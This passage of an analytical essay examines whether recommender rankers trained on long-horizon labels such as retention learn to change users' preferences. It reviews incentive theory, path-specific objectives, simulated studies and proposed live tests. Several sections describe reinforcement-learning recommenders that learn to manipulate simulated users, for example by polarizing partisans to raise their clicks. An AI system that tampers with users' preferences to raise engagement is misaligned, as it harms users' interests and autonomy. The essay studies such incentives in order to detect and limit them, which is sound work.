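Companies also limit how much these systems can change. Facebook adjusted the threshold for notifications so that the new policy would send about as many as the old one. RecoMind started from the production ranker's parameters and took its rewards from that ranker's predictions, partly to keep the new policy close to the old. Kuaishou's retention system can change only eight weights. Such limits make a launch safer, but they also rule out policies very different from the existing one, which may include the ones a supervised ranker would never find.

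Selective publication probably biases the evidence the other way. All the live results above are positive, and all come from the companies that built the systems. A team whose reinforcement learning project lost to the existing ranker has little reason to write a paper about it. Some selection also happens before the live test. Cai and colleagues left TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, out of theirs because its training was too unstable to deploy, although it had beaten the automated weight search in their simulator.

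## How strongly these rankers push on users

Live tests measure how much the platform gains from a longer horizon. A 0.06% rise in retention could come from people liking the app more or finding it harder to stop using, and the log looks the same in both cases. How strongly a ranker pushes users in either direction depends on whether its label includes changes in the user, how long a period the label covers, how well the model separates one recommendation's effect from noise, how much weight the prediction has in the score formula, and how many rounds of training build on one another.

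### Paths through the user

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to check whether a system could gain by changing something, such as a person's opinions. The designer draws a causal influence diagram, with arrows running from each cause to its effects, from the system's decision through to its objective. If a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the opinions to the objective, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive" on the opinions. The exact condition for a variable X is that, under every optimal policy,

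E[ U(X_d) | what the system knows ] ≠ E[ U | what the system knows ]

U is the objective, and U(X_d) is the value U would take if X responded as though the system had chosen d while everything else stayed as it was. The question is whether the system's choice would still affect U if it could influence only X.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that picks posts to get clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional person will click on, for instance, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir people up. Everitt and colleagues suggest optimizing predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user then doesn't increase predicted clicks, but showing posts the user would like still does. They warn that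 the model must predict what the original user would click on, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it by itself.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that a click-trained ranker is not the safe design, even though it also works from predicted clicks, because it can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Engineers usually fit click models to past user data, so if people began to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the recommendations.

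That seems too strong for a ranker whose labels are immediate. As in the chess example, retraining makes the ranker adapt to changes in people, but no video gets a higher label for having caused those changes.

Once the label covers a week, however, the video that started the chess habit gets credit for the clicks that followed. Its predicted total therefore includes the effect of changing the user, which Everitt and colleagues warned against.

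When the label is whether a user returns the next week, a recommendation can affect it almost only by changing what the user remembers, wants or does by habit. The label is the same whether someone comes back because they found good woodworking videos or because they can't stop checking an argument they got into.

Training a ranker on survey answers given seconds after a video rewards it much less for changing the user. A flattering video might still get five stars by improving the user's mood, but the rating doesn't reward it for making later videos more appealing. If the platform asked a week later whether people were glad they had used the app, earlier recommendations could again score higher by changing the user. Unlike a return visit, though, that answer could at least distinguish enjoyment from regret.

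### Leaving out part of the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system only on effects that don't pass through certain parts of the world. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The system then maximizes

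E[ reward | action a, delicate part as it would have been under a default action ]

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent trained as if the person will stay put takes the long way, because under that assumption the short way is always blocked. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

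The idea is hard to apply to a feed. Suppose a video raises the chance that a user visits next week from 50% to 56%. Two of the six points come from the user discovering that the app has good recipes, and four come from a new craving for celebrity gossip. If the designers treat the craving as delicate, the video should get credit for only two points, but the log shows only the total of six. If they treat everything in the user's mind as delicate, the two points from the recipes don't count either, and almost none of the video's effect on revisits can be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments spanning more than one step can't identify such partial effects without further assumptions, which designers can make in a simulator.

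They tested the method on the toy news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which a selection process copies the most accurate recommenders. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, meaning how often they come back, because they considered it fine to build loyalty through good service. When the selection process measured accuracy against interests the recommender had not influenced, users' interests drifted less across 100 runs. Accuracy was about the same, and loyalty changed as much as before.

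Some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused a little, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender caused more because it showed them the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are also harmless. Their division also does not protect against a ranker trained on revisits, since the label measures loyalty and the simulation cannot represent users who are loyal but unhappy.

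### Simulated shifts in preferences

Causal diagrams can show that an incentive is possible, but Everitt and colleagues note that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. Simulations can make that comparison, at least for invented users.

Carroll and colleagues modelled a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. At each of ten steps, the recommender chose one of six mixes of content, and the user picked an item, usually one close to their preferences. Users then drifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily, an assumption adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users whose preferences lay in two regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences there.

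The team used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize total engagement over time. They scored each one's recommendations by the preferences users developed while using it, by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random content.

| Preferences used to judge the content | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty for shifts |
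|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences under that recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon increased engagement by 31%, but the content had no value by users' initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less. The penalty in the last column favors content that users would also have liked with their initial preferences or after seeing random content. It reversed most of the damage but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

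Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. In their setting, people adopt convenient preferences within ten recommendations, and the recommender clearly benefits from changing those preferences. The result shows how a longer horizon can leave users worse off, but not how often this happens.

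*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a political example in which the system makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. This rule is loosely based on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization on social media.

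The team trained a Q-learning system to maximize clicks. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to these users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, it recommended what they liked. The system went through the same three phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

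Tampering gained the Q-learning system few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a simple policy that recommends at random ten times and then sticks to the source with the best click rate, and it got about as many clicks. They find it worrying that training produced the manipulative policy anyway. However, the simple policy also causes some polarization, since about three of its ten random articles will come from the opposing side. The Q-learning system could also train on simulated users until it found even a small advantage, while a real platform would have to detect that advantage in much noisier data.

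In both studies, people wrote the rule by which users change. *SimUSER* (2025) instead has language models play the users. Its 50 simulated moviegoers saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate both genres higher and very different genres lower. But the language models may be reproducing what their training text says about people warming to familiar things, and the paper says further validation is needed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns more generally that modelling choices shape the results of such simulations.

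None of the simulations here includes a supervised ranker trained on long-term totals. Such a ranker would fall somewhere between the two engagement columns in Carroll and colleagues' results, depending on the other parts of optimization pressure.

### From simulated users to a real ranker

With a longer horizon, a ranker can gain clicks from a smaller change in the user. For the strong left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans, showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 expected clicks now. If the label also counts clicks on the next 20 recommendations, all left-wing, the right-wing article increases total clicks as long as it raises the user's later click rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the label counts only the next five, the rise has to exceed 6 points. If the label is the immediate click, no rise is large enough.

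Whether a single round of training finds this plan depends on the system that produced the log. If that system picked sources at random, only about seven of the next 20 articles are left-wing, and the rise has to be about 4.5 points. The earlier example with W had the same problem, because the old system rarely recommended the follow-up. Here, though, an ordinary click-trained system would supply the follow-up by itself, because it shows more left-wing articles once the user clicks on them more. A ranker fitted to that system's log could give the right-wing article nearly full credit without planning anything. So a ranker's inability to plan protects users less than the example with W suggests.

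Users have some protection, however, because an existing ranker trained on clicks would seldom show right-wing articles to left-wing users. With so few examples, the new ranker may never learn how the articles affect these users. More rounds of training can overcome this lack of data if each ranker shows the articles a little more often. The amount of exploration also matters, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives a mathematical model that relates it to how varied people's preferences are in the long run.

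Noise is probably the largest difference between simulations and real feeds. Suppose a gossip video raises the chance of a visit next week by 0.1 percentage points. If the platform shows it to 10,000 people and about half come back, the standard error is 0.5 points, five times the effect. Spotify's team also couldn't measure the effect of single recommendations on total listening. But a ranker can learn about gossip videos as a group. If 100 million people each see at least one, the standard error falls to 0.005 points, and an effect of 0.1 points is easy to detect.

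This suggests that long-term rankers learn broad patterns, such as that gossip or cliffhangers bring people back, more easily than they learn how to influence a particular person. Acting on a broad pattern can still do harm if it holds for millions of people. The pattern may also not be causal, since more data doesn't remove confounding.

Whether this effect changes the ranking depends on the weight given to predicted revisits. Suppose the gossip video is 2 points less likely to get a click than a recipe video. If predicted clicks have a weight of 1, predicted revisits need a weight above 20 for the gossip video's 0.1-point advantage to put it first. If the model has learned only half of that advantage, the weight has to exceed 40. Engineers who set the weights by intuition might never go that high. Engineers who tune them for retention will keep raising the weight as long as retention improves,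 whether the improvement comes from gossip or recipes.

### Satisfaction and dependence

Supporters of longer horizons cite clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click but leaves the reader annoyed. A label based on clicks records this as a success, while a label that covers the next week also reflects the visits the annoyed reader doesn't make. Spotify's long-term ranker got fewer people to try a podcast, but people listened to the recommended shows on more days. It would be odd to call this a loss for listeners without evidence that they regretted it.

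A long enough horizon might even discourage overuse. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) measures engagement as a rate, one divided by the time between interactions. The rate rises when users get enough out of what they consume and falls when they don't. But interest declines with extended use, so a system that always serves the next item eventually tires people out. Suppose that keeping someone for another half hour tonight adds ten views but leads to three fewer visits later in the month, each worth eight views. A label that stops at the end of the session would show a gain of 10 views, while a monthly label would show a net loss of 14. In this example, training on the monthly label would steer the ranker away from extending the session.

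This argument holds only if overuse reduces later use. When use is compulsive, heavy use tonight may make heavy use tomorrow more likely. In that case, the monthly label rewards both the extra half hour and the later use it leads to.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model showing when each of these arguments holds. The model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items have no value to it. But at any given moment, the impulsive part is in control with probability p and continues regardless.

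With q at 0.8, a session contains five useful items on average. With p at 0.9, the user watches nine more before managing to stop. Suppose each useful item is worth 3 to the reflective part and every item takes time worth 1. The visit is then worth 15 − 14 = 1, just enough to be worthwhile. If the platform makes its content more tempting and p rises to 0.95, the user watches 19 extra items. The visit now lasts 24 items and is worth 15 − 24 = −9.

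The effect on revisits depends on whether the reflective or impulsive part of the user decides to open the app. The reflective part looks ahead, so it will stay away if visits are no longer worthwhile. A revisit label would then penalize the more tempting content, as supporters of long horizons expect. If the impulsive part opens the app, say after a notification or out of habit, the critics are right, because the longer sessions don't reduce revisits and a label that adds up later viewing rewards the longer sessions.

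Real users presumably do some of both, in proportions that vary from person to person. A ranker could serve most people slightly better while making a small group much more dependent, and either effect would raise average retention. After Facebook's 2018 overhaul, for example, daily use and people's opinions of their feeds moved in opposite directions.

Some evidence from real feeds doesn't isolate the effect of delayed credit. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with a ranking based on what users say they prefer. This comparison is relevant to which label a platform should use, but the two rankings differ in what they count as a good outcome, so a difference in divisive content between them could arise with immediate labels alone. An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological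 one has a similar limitation, because it removes the immediate predictions along with any long-term ones.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

Isolating the effect of crediting recommendations for later outcomes requires comparing two rankers that differ only in how far into the future their training labels extend. Google's SlateQ test on YouTube came close, but it measured engagement, which would rise whether users became more satisfied or more dependent. A more informative test would keep that design and add outcomes that satisfaction and dependence would affect differently.

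The platform could ask people beforehand how much time they want to spend on the app, and compare their answers with the time they actually spend. It could also offer everyone a daily time limit and count how many accept it. If the longer horizon makes visits more satisfying, people should still be glad of most of the extra visits a week later, and the number who accept a limit shouldn't rise. If it makes people dependent, visits and accepted limits should rise together, and more users should exceed the time they had planned. It would also help to separately count visits that follow a notification, since users are less likely to have made those by reflective choice.

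Surveys after the test can't show on their own whether a recommender served users well, because users whose preferences it changed will answer according to their new preferences. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst when judged by their original ones. But judging only by original preferences would count someone who never cared about chess and now loves it as harmed by the recommender.

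*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good outcome when a system can change what people want. Each one either risks allowing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A platform would therefore do better to report results judged by users' earlier preferences and by their later ones than to treat either as the true measure.

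At the end of the test, the platform could move both groups to the same feed for several weeks. If people from the long-horizon group still choose more gossip than the others, the ranker has changed what they look for. If the difference disappears immediately, the ranker had mostly changed what they were shown. A lasting change could still be good, so the platform would also need to consider the time limits and the survey answers.

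Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating such shifts before launch, using a model of users trained on past recommendations and choices. In their simulation, the estimates correctly ranked the penalized long-term recommender above the unpenalized one, but they overrated the unpenalized one, at 8.91 on the three measures combined against a true score of 6.33. The method also assumes the designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. It could rule out some bad candidates, but a live test would still have to run for months. Kuaishou's gains in retention kept growing for 80 days, and a dependence that builds through habit might take as long to appear.
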